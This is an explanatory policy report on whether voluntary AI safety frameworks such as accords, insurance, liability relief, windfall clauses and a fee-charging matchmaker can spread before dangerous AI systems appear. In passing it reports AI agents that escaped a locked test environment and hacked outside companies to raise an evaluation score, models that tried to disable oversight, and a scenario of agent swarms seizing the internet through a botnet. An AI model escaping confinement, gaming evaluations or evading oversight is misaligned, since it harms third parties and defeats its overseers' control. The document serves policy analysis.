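# Can voluntary AI economic frameworks reach global adoption before dangerous systems appear?

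## What a voluntary AI economic framework is and what it must do in time

A voluntary AI economic framework is an arrangement in which members accept duties about artificial intelligence in return for economic benefits, without any state compelling them to. The members are mostly companies that develop AI models, sometimes states, and in one group of proposals the AI systems themselves. Typical duties are to test a model before release, admit outside auditors, hold back a model that fails its tests, or slow development for a time. The benefits can be cheaper insurance, customers, finance, chips, or a share of someone else's profits. The term covers proposals that mostly go by other names and differ in many other ways, but they all assume that self-interest can spread safety measures to places where no law requires them.

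Voluntary frameworks have drawn attention because there is little binding AI law in the United States, where most frontier developers (the companies with some of the most capable models) have their headquarters. Federal AI legislation had largely stalled by the end of November 2026, as Stanton reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), although the Democrats who take over both houses of Congress in January may try to pass a bill. The question is whether, before somebody builds a dangerous system, a voluntary framework could spread widely enough to constrain even the companies that refuse to join. Another worry is that joining early would put companies at a competitive disadvantage in the meantime.

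### Five families

The simplest voluntary frameworks are company pledges and accords. In September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

Other proposals tie certification to insurance or to protection from lawsuits. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* describes a version in which insurers write the safety standards, audit developers and set premiums based on the audits. Profit- and benefit-sharing proposals instead aim to reduce the advantage of winning the AI race. Under the windfall clause, a developer promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits, so that its rivals lose less by coming second.

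Clubs of states would share chips, models or market access with governments that accept common duties. The closest example in force is probably the White House's *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which offers other countries American chips, models and software. Its opening clause is about economic growth, national security and competitiveness, so the order is better evidence that the reward exists than that anyone has made it conditional on a safety duty.

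An unusual family of frameworks would let AI systems make contracts and hold property. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems with these rights, which corporations already have, would have reason to trade with people instead of fighting them. The idea has also spread outside academia. Brakel notes in *Should AIs be people too?* (2026) that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times* in June.

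Property rights for AI systems fit the definition awkwardly, because the duties fall on the software rather than its developer. But adoption still depends on the same companies and states, since no AI system can own anything until at least one legislature changes its law, and a developer would still have to give up control of its product. Some insurance proposals may not be strictly voluntary either. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* uses car insurance as a model for AI, and nearly every US state makes car insurance compulsory.

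### Members, holdouts and coverage

An early adopter is a company or state that accepts the duties before most of its rivals do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the clearest current case. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to admitting embedded evaluators, outside testers with access much like an employee's, without waiting for anyone else to do so. In November, the company postponed the start of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei calls this pacing, which means limiting the speed of frontier development so that safety work can keep up. No framework compensates Anthropic for the delay, so any benefit to the company has to come from recruits,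 customers and reputation.

A holdout is a company or state that can build advanced AI but never joins the framework. A defector joins and then breaks its duties, openly or in secret, for instance by training a larger model than it reports. Better incentives might persuade a holdout to join, but exposing a secret defector requires inspection.

Coverage is the share of those able to build dangerous systems who are bound by the framework's duties and keep them. Signatories that cannot build such systems do not count towards it. Suppose ten companies in the world can build a dangerous system. Nine of them sign and comply, and all the remaining danger comes from the tenth. If ninety small firms that could never train a frontier model also sign, the framework has ninety-nine signatories, but its coverage is still 90%.

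Even that percentage flatters the framework. Give each of the ten builders, while outside the duties, a chance *p* of building a dangerous system in some period, and assume for simplicity that members who keep the duties have no chance of doing so. With *k* builders outside, the chance that at least one of them does it is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

if their chances are independent. Take *p* to be 30%. With nobody covered the danger is about 97%; with five covered it is still 83%; with nine covered it is 30%. So the first five members lower it by 14 percentage points and the last five by 83. The numbers are invented, and independence is surely wrong for companies that copy one another, but within this simple model each new member buys more safety than the one before, whatever the value of *p*. That is awkward for early adopters, who take on the cost at the point where their joining buys the least.

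Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) observe in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that through the end of 2024, only a few nations and large technology companies had the money and data to develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. They add that this would change if others could build successfully on open models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter it. Each strong open-weight release may increase the number of capable builders, so the share of them that a framework covers can fall even if no member leaves.

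The White House Accord is a useful test of the counting rule. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as the signatories. These companies make up a large part of the American AI frontier, though Nvidia mainly sells chips to the others. The list includes no Chinese developer.

A framework does not need every capable builder to join if it can bind those that don't. It can make staying outside less attractive than joining, as when insurers refuse to cover uncertified models or large customers refuse to buy them. It can also rely on chip controls, which take away the means to build outside. In January, Amodei argued that China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity and that nobody should help its AI industry during those years (SiliconANGLE, 2026). But governments impose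 chip controls, so a framework that relies on them is voluntary only for its members.

A voluntary framework can bind actors through markets only if it is large enough. A boycott by three small customers, for example, would not force anyone to comply. If the benefit of membership grows with the number of members, the framework has a network effect. When that effect is strong enough, there may be a tipping point, a level of membership above which the remaining actors gain by joining. Below that level, members have to cover the cost some other way.

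### What counts as a dangerous system

A dangerous system is an AI system that can cause catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control, as judged by a capability threshold written down in advance. The threshold might be that a model can break into well-defended networks without human help, or that it can guide a person with little training through making a biological weapon. The choice of threshold determines the deadline for global adoption, and people who disagree about the deadline often have different thresholds in mind.

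If the threshold for a dangerous system is low, the deadline has already passed. Some developers have reported models that exceed limits they set themselves, and a framework that starts now can only affect later systems. An incident in July 2026 also suggests that the deadline has passed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, AI systems acting with little supervision, escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The attack did little economic damage, and few people would call it a catastrophe.

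Amodei uses the same incident to describe a higher threshold. In September he worried that within 6–12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Someone else might reserve the word "dangerous" for full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work. Two people who agree on how fast safety frameworks spread could therefore disagree on whether the frameworks will reach global adoption before dangerous systems appear, because one is thinking of the July agents and the other of recursive self-improvement.

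A model past the threshold is able to cause a catastrophe, but it is less worrying if its developer guards the weights, tests it and limits who may use it, as the duties are meant to ensure. The relevant date is therefore when somebody completes a dangerous system outside those duties. There is no agreement on whether models already past a threshold count as such systems, because people disagree about whether a company's own safety policy is a duty.

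### The inequality

The question then comes down to a comparison of two lengths of time, both counted from today:

$$T_{\text{coverage}} < T_{\text{danger}}$$

$T_{\text{coverage}}$ is the time until coverage is sufficient, meaning that enough capable builders fulfill the duties that the rest are bound too. $T_{\text{danger}}$ is the time until the first dangerous system that the duties don't cover appears. A voluntary framework succeeds only if $T_{\text{coverage}}$ is shorter than $T_{\text{danger}}$.

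Adoption continues after companies sign a framework. The Accord's signatories signed in September. According to CNA, they have until the end of December to hire an external auditor and until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for internal controls in place. That is four months from signing to a specific duty, for six companies in one country that already wanted to take part. Recruiting reluctant participants and checking compliance would take more time. The insurance route may be even slower, since cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

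The right-hand side has more structure. A dangerous system outside the duties can come from a holdout or from a defector, and the earlier of the two sets the deadline:

$$T_{\text{danger}} = \min\left(T_{\text{frontier}} + L,\ T_{\text{defector}}\right)$$

$T_{\text{frontier}}$ is the time until the members' best model reaches the threshold. *L* is the holdout lag, which is how far in time a holdout's best model trails the members' best model. It is negative if the holdout is in the lead. $T_{\text{defector}}$ is the time until a member that breaks its duties reaches the threshold, and a defector at the frontier has no lag to make up.

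Pacing postpones the outside date only to the extent that holdouts depend on the members' work, by copying published methods, training on the outputs of members' models or stealing the weights. If the members slow down by six months, $T_{\text{frontier}}$ grows by six months, but a holdout that works independently does not slow down, so *L* shrinks by six months and the sum does not change. Pacing can still be worthwhile, because members use the time to make their own models safer. Better security affects *L* more directly. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic postponed its training run partly to strengthen the protection of its model weights.

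Nobody knows either date, so the answer should be a probability. Even a framework that satisfies the inequality by covering every capable builder in time could fail because its members promised too little. Anthropic's own conduct gives some idea of the gap between what a law might require and what a company does voluntarily. Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait about 60–90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Without such a law binding its competitors, Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

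### Three positions and where they part

Some people expect that joining will benefit participants and that adoption will spread. According to RNWY's *Should AI Have Property Rights* (2026), P.A. Lopez of the AI Rights Institute holds that no global treaty is needed, only one jurisdiction to start, insurers to enforce the rules and markets to spread them. RNWY sells identity services for AI agents, so it has an interest in the question.

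Others think that only binding rules will hold. They see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by racing whatever its rivals do, though all of them would prefer that nobody raced. They want governments to change the payoffs. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made a more limited request, asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026).

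The remaining camp argues against aiming for global adoption in the first place. Kerry and colleagues call efforts to consolidate international AI governance premature and prefer a "network of networks", in which overlapping groups build critical mass outward from a small core. They argue that the core for military AI guardrails is the United States and China, and that no broader consensus is possible until those two agree.

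Amodei belongs partly to each of the first two camps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he describes a "Race to the Top", in which recruits, customers and the press reward a careful company until its rivals copy it, and he calls these forces very strong. In the same essay he asks for legislation and presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards it. So the camps can recommend some of the same near-term steps, and they disagree mainly about what happens if legislation never passes.

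It turns on six points:

- The payoffs of the race. Can a developer ever gain by holding back while others do not, and under what conditions?
- Tipping points: whether there is a level of membership, short of everybody, at which the remaining builders come in of their own accord.
- The record of early movers, that is, whether companies that bound themselves first lost money, staff or market position by it, and whether anyone followed them.
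- The holdouts. It matters who they are, how far behind they are, and whether anything the members control can reach them.
- Checking and legality. Members need some way of catching a defector, and competition law may forbid rivals to agree on a slower pace at all; Amodei himself concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support.
- Time, which is the inequality with real numbers in it.

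## The case that joining will pay and adoption will spread

The rewards that optimists propose for joining a voluntary framework range from freedom from lawsuits to a steady supply of recruits. They differ a lot in who would provide them and in how much anyone would receive today.

### Freedom from liability

The most ambitious reward is relief from legal liability. Lopez's *AI Legal Personhood* proposes a new legal status, the Digital Entity, for AI systems that act on their own. A system would go through months of assessment, register with an authority and take out liability insurance suited to its work. It would then own its earnings, pay for its own computing and be liable for its own mistakes.

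Lopez gives the example of a large company whose AI system loses $50 million through a decision that no human approved. Under current law, the company bears the loss. If the system were a Digital Entity, its own assets and its insurer would bear it. In exchange, the developer gradually gives up ownership. For example, a medical system might spend 60% of its time working for its developer and 40% working for outside clients until it had paid off its debt.

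On this account, rivals would follow because they would still carry the liability that the early adopter had shed. Lopez also expects countries to compete, because Digital Entities would concentrate where the law recognises them. Insurers would police dangerous systems by charging them more. Agent Community, in a profile of Lopez's institute, adds that a system nobody will insure would lose access to hosting and financial services.

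Under the plan in Lopez's paper, one country could start, but he also calls for mutual recognition treaties, so that a system registered in the United States keeps its status when it serves European clients. RNWY's summary, which says that one jurisdiction is enough and no global treaty is necessary, leaves out this second part. Lopez's timetable puts pilots and draft laws in 2025–2027, international agreements in 2027–2030 and routine use in 2030–2035. No company can collect the reward in the meantime, and Lopez concedes that the timetable looks optimistic given how slowly international law moves.

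RNWY also reports the objection that corporations could shift blame onto AI "shells" with no assets. Lopez's answer is compulsory insurance, which works for a $50 million mistake but works badly for a catastrophe, because an insurer pays only up to the policy limit. Lopez leaves pricing to the market and expects it to develop as cyber insurance did.

The entry test is a bigger problem. To qualify, a system must make autonomous decisions "inconsistent with human control", and a system that only carries out commands fails. The developer therefore gets liability relief for building an AI system that it does not control, which is close to what most safety duties try to prevent. Lopez would reply that control makes AI systems dangerous by teaching them to deceive, and he points to tests in which models tried to disable oversight. Those tests show that some models resist control under some conditions,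 but not that the same models would behave well if they owned property.

In the AI Rights Institute's *Play the New Interactive AI Rights Game*, Lopez says that after reading for six days about the dangers of advanced AI, he himself found it hard to believe that a rights framework would have more than temporary value against systems so much faster than people. He later concluded that the problem is probably solvable, but he set aside any solution that depended on voluntary corporate limits, which he called "largely fantastical" without a high-profile disaster. That view is awkward for his own market-led plan, which would need developers to volunteer their systems.

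### Trade with AI systems

Lopez borrows part of his argument from Salib and Goldstein, who give governments a selfish reason to grant AI systems rights. They model people and advanced AI systems as players in a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, which Lopez reproduces, each side gets 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each.

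Contract and property rights change this by allowing repeated trade. People might, for instance, trade computing power for a cure for a cancer. Each exchange adds a little to the value of peace, and an attack would end all future exchanges. Lopez calculates that it takes about 1,667 trades for the accumulated gains to exceed anything either side could win by attacking.

Adoption is hard because the developer bears the loss while the gains are spread over everybody. Salib and Goldstein themselves explain why a company would be reluctant. A system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement with 80% overlap, so the owner wants to be free to switch the first one off or reprogram it. A developer that gave up this freedom would, by their argument, make the world a little safer, but its competitors would benefit from the extra safety without giving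 up their own freedom.

The economist Guive Assadi, as summarised by RNWY, argues that if AI systems could demand wages, developers would recover their training costs only from systems that wanted to pay them back. Companies would then have a commercial reason to align their systems well. But this gives them little reason to ask for wage rights in the first place, because a company that owns its system outright already collects all the revenue.

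People also disagree about how long the bargain would last. A commenter on *Beyond Control*, a post in favour of AI rights on the forum LessWrong, objected that the wealth of AI systems would outgrow humanity's until they could ignore people. Salib and Goldstein reply by appealing to comparative advantage. Even if AI systems were better at every task, their time could be so valuable that they would gain by paying people to do the less valuable work. This might keep trade going for a long time, but according to RNWY, Salib and Goldstein accept that the gains from trade could eventually run out. Assadi thinks the argument fails altogether if a single AI system can improve itself explosively within days, which he considers 5–10% likely.

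### Premiums and exclusions

Companies that build and use AI can be insured without creating a new kind of legal person, and insurers have spread safety standards before. The Institute for Law & AI describes how fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged brick construction and improved firefighters' equipment. When electricity brought new hazards, property insurers funded standards and certification.

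The same thing could happen with AI in two ways. Insurers could base premiums on audits, so that a careful developer would recover some of what it spent on safety. Or they could exclude AI from ordinary business policies and restore the cover only for customers who use audited models. The second method would also pressure a developer that never bought insurance, because its customers would have to choose between its model and their cover.

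So far insurers have introduced AI exclusions but no way for businesses to regain the coverage. CSIS observed that most business liability policies seemed to cover AI by default, but that insurers were preparing to exclude some or all uses because they found the risks too broad, diverse and obscure to price. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that exclusions have applied to policies renewed since January 2026. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording, has made its AI exclusions available to every insurer in the American market.

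A Swiss company with American insurance and a German manufacturer with cover from Lloyd's of London can face the same exclusion without any legislation. This is encouraging for the optimists because a safety condition added to the wording could cross borders just as easily. But an exclusion alone doesn't distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* describes the hopeful theory that safer systems will earn lower premiums, and also the possibility that companies will insure themselves instead.

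The inducement looks weakest for catastrophes. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $20 billion a year, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $2 billion. If it buys a policy that pays up to $1 billion, the fair premium is $10 million a year, ignoring smaller claims and the insurer's costs. A safety measure that halved the risk would cut the expected harm by $10 billion a year and the company's premium by $5 million.

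These figures are invented, but the gap exists whenever the possible damage is far larger than the policy limit. Five million dollars might pay for some extra testing, but it would not persuade a frontier developer to postpone a model for six weeks.

Defenders of insurance reply that controls that stop an AI agent from breaking into a customer's network may also reduce the chance of something much worse, so an insurer that cares only about ordinary claims could still improve safety. They add that insurers could pool their capital. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) examines shared compensation for nuclear liability, vaccine injury and financial risk as a model that might work for AI, but warns that structural constraints limit how far it would carry over. AI Frontiers argues for requiring developers to buy liability insurance, because customer demand alone gives too weak a signal and an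 insurer with its own money at stake would insist on honest safety ratings.

Compulsory insurance with a high coverage limit would make the discount much larger, but the scheme would no longer be voluntary. A voluntary scheme can probably reward good practice in everyday uses of AI, but it offers very little reward for preventing the kind of harm that makes a system dangerous.

### What certification earns in California

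A state can add to the reward for joining a voluntary framework by protecting certified companies from lawsuits, which lawyers call a safe harbour. California came close to creating a strong one. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version of the bill would have given civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified the model.

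Governor Gavin Newsom signed a different SB 813 on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which is about "independent verification organizations". The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary and says it will convene working groups to help identify safety standards. Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, the same day. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and, from that date, bars unregistered auditors from conducting covered audits.

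California's new AI laws do not require developers to submit to audits, despite the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that neither law makes an audit a condition of doing business in the state, but that under one of them an audit can help mitigate legal liability for AI harms. Certification therefore still provides some legal protection, though much less than the immunity in the 2025 draft. A company can predict the value of immunity, but the value of mitigation probably depends on how a court weighs the audit in a particular case, and no insurer or developer can reliably estimate it yet.

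The audits are also narrower than the word "certification" suggests. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, and does not establish that a model cannot cause a catastrophe.

AI Frontiers objects that, under this model, the developer hires its own auditor. AB 1405 partly addresses this. According to Mondaq, it forbids auditors to review their own earlier work or to take on a client when a financial interest would likely impair their objectivity. Nobody may audit work for which they had material responsibility at the client within the previous 12 months, and auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years. These rules address obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor that wants the same client's business next year still has a reason to be lenient, and it does not have to pay if the model later causes harm.

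The Californian framework could spread, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in California and a developer that sells the same model everywhere would presumably prefer one audit to several. Xinhua reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that a separate Californian regime could fragment standards still developing nationally and internationally. Newsom also seems impatient. On 18 September he signed an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier companies. If California goes that far, developers may accept audits now to influence the compulsory version, which would be a stronger motive than the legal protection.

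### The Race to the Top

Amodei's "Race to the Top" needs no insurer or legislature and works mostly through hiring. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that "almost without fail" the other companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

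The early adopter pays for the practice and gets better recruits in return. A rival should copy it when the recruits it would otherwise lose are worth more than the practice costs. Once every company has copied it, the practice no longer gives any of them a recruiting advantage, but a company that dropped it would lose candidates. A cheap and visible practice could therefore spread through the industry and stay there without any agreement. Some safety measures may spread even without competition for recruits. If Anthropic publishes a technique that makes models safer and costs little to use, rivals can adopt it for their own benefit.

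This is the only inducement here that already operates at frontier companies. Amodei says Anthropic has recruited thousands of people since its founding, but his evidence is his own account of his company's influence. A rival can show interest without adopting a framework, and job candidates can see whether a company publishes its test results much more easily than whether it follows its rules when no one is checking.

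Losing a few excellent researchers might well persuade a company to publish more about its models, but it is much less likely to persuade the company to hold back a model worth billions of dollars. Developers in other countries may not be competing for the same researchers.

The adoption of embedded evaluators partly fits Amodei's theory. Anthropic went first, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord later advocated similar steps across the industry. But the White House had its own reasons for wanting an accord after a summer in which AI agents hacked outside companies, so the order of events doesn't show how much of the change came from recruits.

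Amodei acknowledges that the Race to the Top has a major drawback: it works best for a company in the lead, which has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. The strategy may therefore bring the $T_{\text{frontier}}$ deadline closer while it improves coverage. He argues that Anthropic's record vindicates the trade-off, and that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in front.

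### Sharing the winnings

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause in 2020. Signing costs a developer almost nothing today because the developer pays only if it makes extraordinary profits. That makes the clause easy to adopt, but it also means early adopters gain only a good reputation for now.

A simple model gives an idea of how much a developer would have to share. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, takes it from earlier work by D. Tan. Suppose advanced AI is worth *V*, and the follower in the race gets a share *S* of it. The leader spends *I* to deploy first. There is a probability *π* that deployment is safe, and if it is not, both companies suffer damage *D*. Their expected payoffs are

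$$\text{Leader} = (1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I$$

$$\text{Follower} = S\pi V-(1-\pi)D$$

The expected damage is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a company compares leading with following. Leading is better as soon as *V* exceeds

$$V_P=\frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}$$

But leading has a positive expected payoff only when *V* exceeds

$$V_S=\frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\pi}$$

If $V_P$ is lower than $V_S$, each company races in the range between them even though it expects to lose by racing. Tan calls this range the Suicide Region.

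Suppose *I* is $10 billion, *D* is $1 trillion, *S* is 20% and *π* is 90%. The companies then start racing at a value of about $19 billion, although winning is not worth the risk until about $153 billion. Raising the follower's share to 30% only moves this range to about $28–175 billion, and the range disappears when the share reaches about 48%. With these invented numbers, a clause must divide the winnings almost equally to remove the incentive for a reckless race.

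Kapelko treats windfall clauses as such an equal split between leader and follower. A clause that sent the money to charity would reduce the winner's gain without compensating the loser. Under either kind of clause, someone must collect from a company that has just become extraordinarily rich and powerful. Kapelko objects that this requires an outside authority with coercive power, and none exists worldwide. A developer could sign a contract that its home courts would enforce, but its rivals would have to believe in advance that the courts could do so.

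### A matchmaker that charges for speed

Kapelko's alternative is meant to pay for itself and start with a single deal. An independent matchmaker would pair AI companies that could gain by sharing computing power, data or research discoveries. It would charge them a Pigouvian fee, equal to the harm an activity does to everyone else, and spend the money on alignment research.

If two companies are worth $V_i$ and $V_j$, cooperation raises their combined value by $(k-1)(V_i+V_j)$, where *k* is greater than 1, and they split the gain equally. They will use the matchmaker if its fee is lower than both this gain and the cost of arranging a deal themselves. Kapelko assumes that direct deals are expensive, because companies must find assets that fit together, agree on intellectual property and check each other's compliance.

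Cooperation without a fee would make things worse, since the companies would reach deployment sooner and have less time for safety research. The fee is therefore

$$r^*=\lambda e^{-\lambda\tau}D\,\frac{2(k-1)}{\mu}$$

Here *τ* is the time spent on safety research before deployment, *λ* is the rate at which that research succeeds, and *μ* is the rate at which the companies' value grows. The probability of safe deployment is $\pi=1-e^{-\lambda\tau}$. As the fund grows, *λ* rises and deployment becomes safer, until the Suicide Region disappears.

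A company that met a partner through the matchmaker could save its half of the next fee by dealing with that partner directly. If the matchmaker found out, it would exclude the company from future deals. Kapelko argues that exclusion is a serious threat in an industry with so few companies, and compares them to diamond dealers, who have long enforced bargains among themselves this way. The first deal would pay for some safety research, so the scheme would not need many members before it became useful.

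The weak point is whether companies would agree to pay. Kapelko's working hypothesis is that for large companies the gain from cooperation far exceeds any reasonable fee. That can be checked against the formula. For two companies of equal value *V*, the factor $(k-1)$ appears in both the gain and the fee and cancels out, so a deal is worthwhile only if

$$V>\frac{\lambda(1-\pi)D}{\mu}$$

With the earlier numbers, if safety research lasts two years and the companies' value grows by 30% a year, *λ* is about 1.15, and each company must be worth more than about $384 billion before the deal pays. That is well above the range in which the race is self-destructive. If the possible damage is $10 trillion, this threshold rises to about $3.8 trillion, so a worse catastrophe makes it harder to find companies that would pay the full fee. The matchmaker could charge less, but Kapelko warns that a fee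 below the harm subsidises the damage it is supposed to prevent.

The research fund also has to be effective. With the same figures for cost, damage and the follower's share, the Suicide Region closes only when the chance of an unsafe deployment falls to about 1 in 300. Some alignment research also makes models more capable, and Kapelko proves that if too much of the funded work has this side effect, no number of deals lets safety catch up. Kapelko proposes funding only projects that score low on a measure of how much they contribute to capabilities, but acknowledges that there is no agreed criterion for interpretability, the study of how models work internally, which would be among the fund's top priorities.

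Nobody has measured most of the quantities in the model, so it cannot yet predict how much a member would gain. The model also leaves out the largest potential holdouts. Government programmes could ignore the matchmaker, and export controls already rule out most deals between American and Chinese developers. Kapelko's more realistic scenario is a network among companies in the same bloc, but a government could still draw those companies away with its own money or legal protection.

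## The case that only binding rules will hold

People who want binding rules expect only careful companies to adopt voluntary frameworks. They argue first that a company that holds back puts itself at a disadvantage. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling Anthropic's six-week postponement "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

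Most of the benefit of a delay goes to people outside the company that delays. Suppose ten developers are racing. Each company's delay costs it $3 billion and reduces the expected damage to the world by $50 billion, 2% of which would have fallen on that company. A developer that delays alone pays $3 billion for $1 billion worth of safety. If all ten delay, each gets $10 billion worth for the same price. But any one of them would do better by carrying on while the other nine delay, because it would get $9 billion worth for nothing. The numbers are invented, but they show how a developer can sincerely want a law that slows everyone down and still refuse to go first. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) calls this a collective action problem, the standard term.

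A company that would gladly hold back if its rivals did also has trouble finding out whether they are, so each company waits for the others. Outsiders know when a company releases a model, but not whether it spent the previous month using that model to build the next one. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

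Rewards for joining might make up the missing $2 billion for some companies, but they work best on developers that already worry about the danger and so need the least persuading. The developers that stay out are likely to be the least careful ones, whose participation matters most. Amodei calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method of pacing because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*).

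A law also makes restraint easier, because nobody falls behind if everyone has to wait. And it can remove a legal risk. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a private agreement among rivals to slow down could count as a restriction of output under American antitrust law.

### What people inside the companies ask for

In July 2026, employees of competing developers described the same trap in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that society may need the option to buy time, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Their only request was that the US government back international work on technical and regulatory tools for pacing automated AI development.

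The signatories did not ask for a slowdown now or promise anything on behalf of their employers, so they gave up little by signing. The statement is informative mainly because they include people who would have to carry out a slowdown, and they say the tools for one do not exist. Among them are the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Amodei.

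Not everyone at the AI companies thinks the law has to come first. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally.

By mid-July, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI, all within five weeks, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Washington intervened twice in that period to restrict or delay access to frontier models, so the government evidently already had some power over them. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that the three chief executives agree about the problem but disagree about how much power Washington should hold.

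### Amodei's three steps and five principles

Amodei has changed his mind about slowing AI development. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January Amodei still thought a slowdown was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would keep going if democracies slowed down. By September he thought AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the July attack by OpenAI's agents had alarmed him.

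Amodei's September essay proposes three steps, which need not happen in order. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law requires it. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says that because laws take time, companies should work together on standards in parallel.

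The essay of 30 November turns the plan into five principles for American legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises them in detail. Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed private bodies would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.

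The fourth principle is a speed limit. Once a developer had a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait perhaps 60–90 days before using that model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for safety and security research. Amodei compares this to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would not by itself stop the developer from selling the model.

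Under the fifth principle, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds and the safety measures for each. It could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a threshold without those measures, even if the model posed no imminent danger. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power.

Amodei's plan also removes one of the rewards that voluntary schemes offer. California's new framework can reduce an audited company's legal liability, but Amodei writes that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability at all. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this passage and agrees. A compulsory rule does not need to attract members, so it can leave companies open to lawsuits.

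Critics accuse Amodei of wanting a law that protects Anthropic from competition. The American Conservative calls the result a cartel, because established companies can afford compliance and new ones may not be able to. How much the law would burden new companies depends largely on its threshold for training compute. According to a claim published by Hot Air, draft legislation that Anthropic circulated in Congress covers any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about 1% of what current frontier models use. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶. Amodei says the rules he supports apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. A low threshold would cover more of the developers that might build a dangerous system, but it would also support his critics' case.

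### National law first

The case for starting with national law is that the United States has jurisdiction over most frontier developers. *How to pace the US frontier*, by a group of AI forecasters at AI Futures Project, argues that the country could already require its companies to pace development with essentially no further preparation, although preparation would make the policy cheaper and more effective.

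The campaign group ControlAI would start by building institutions. Its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) asked for a permanent American regulator, independent of the Commerce Department, with authority over the most capable models. A separate briefing for other countries notes that company commitments remain voluntary and proposes turning national AI safety institutes into regulators of the same kind.

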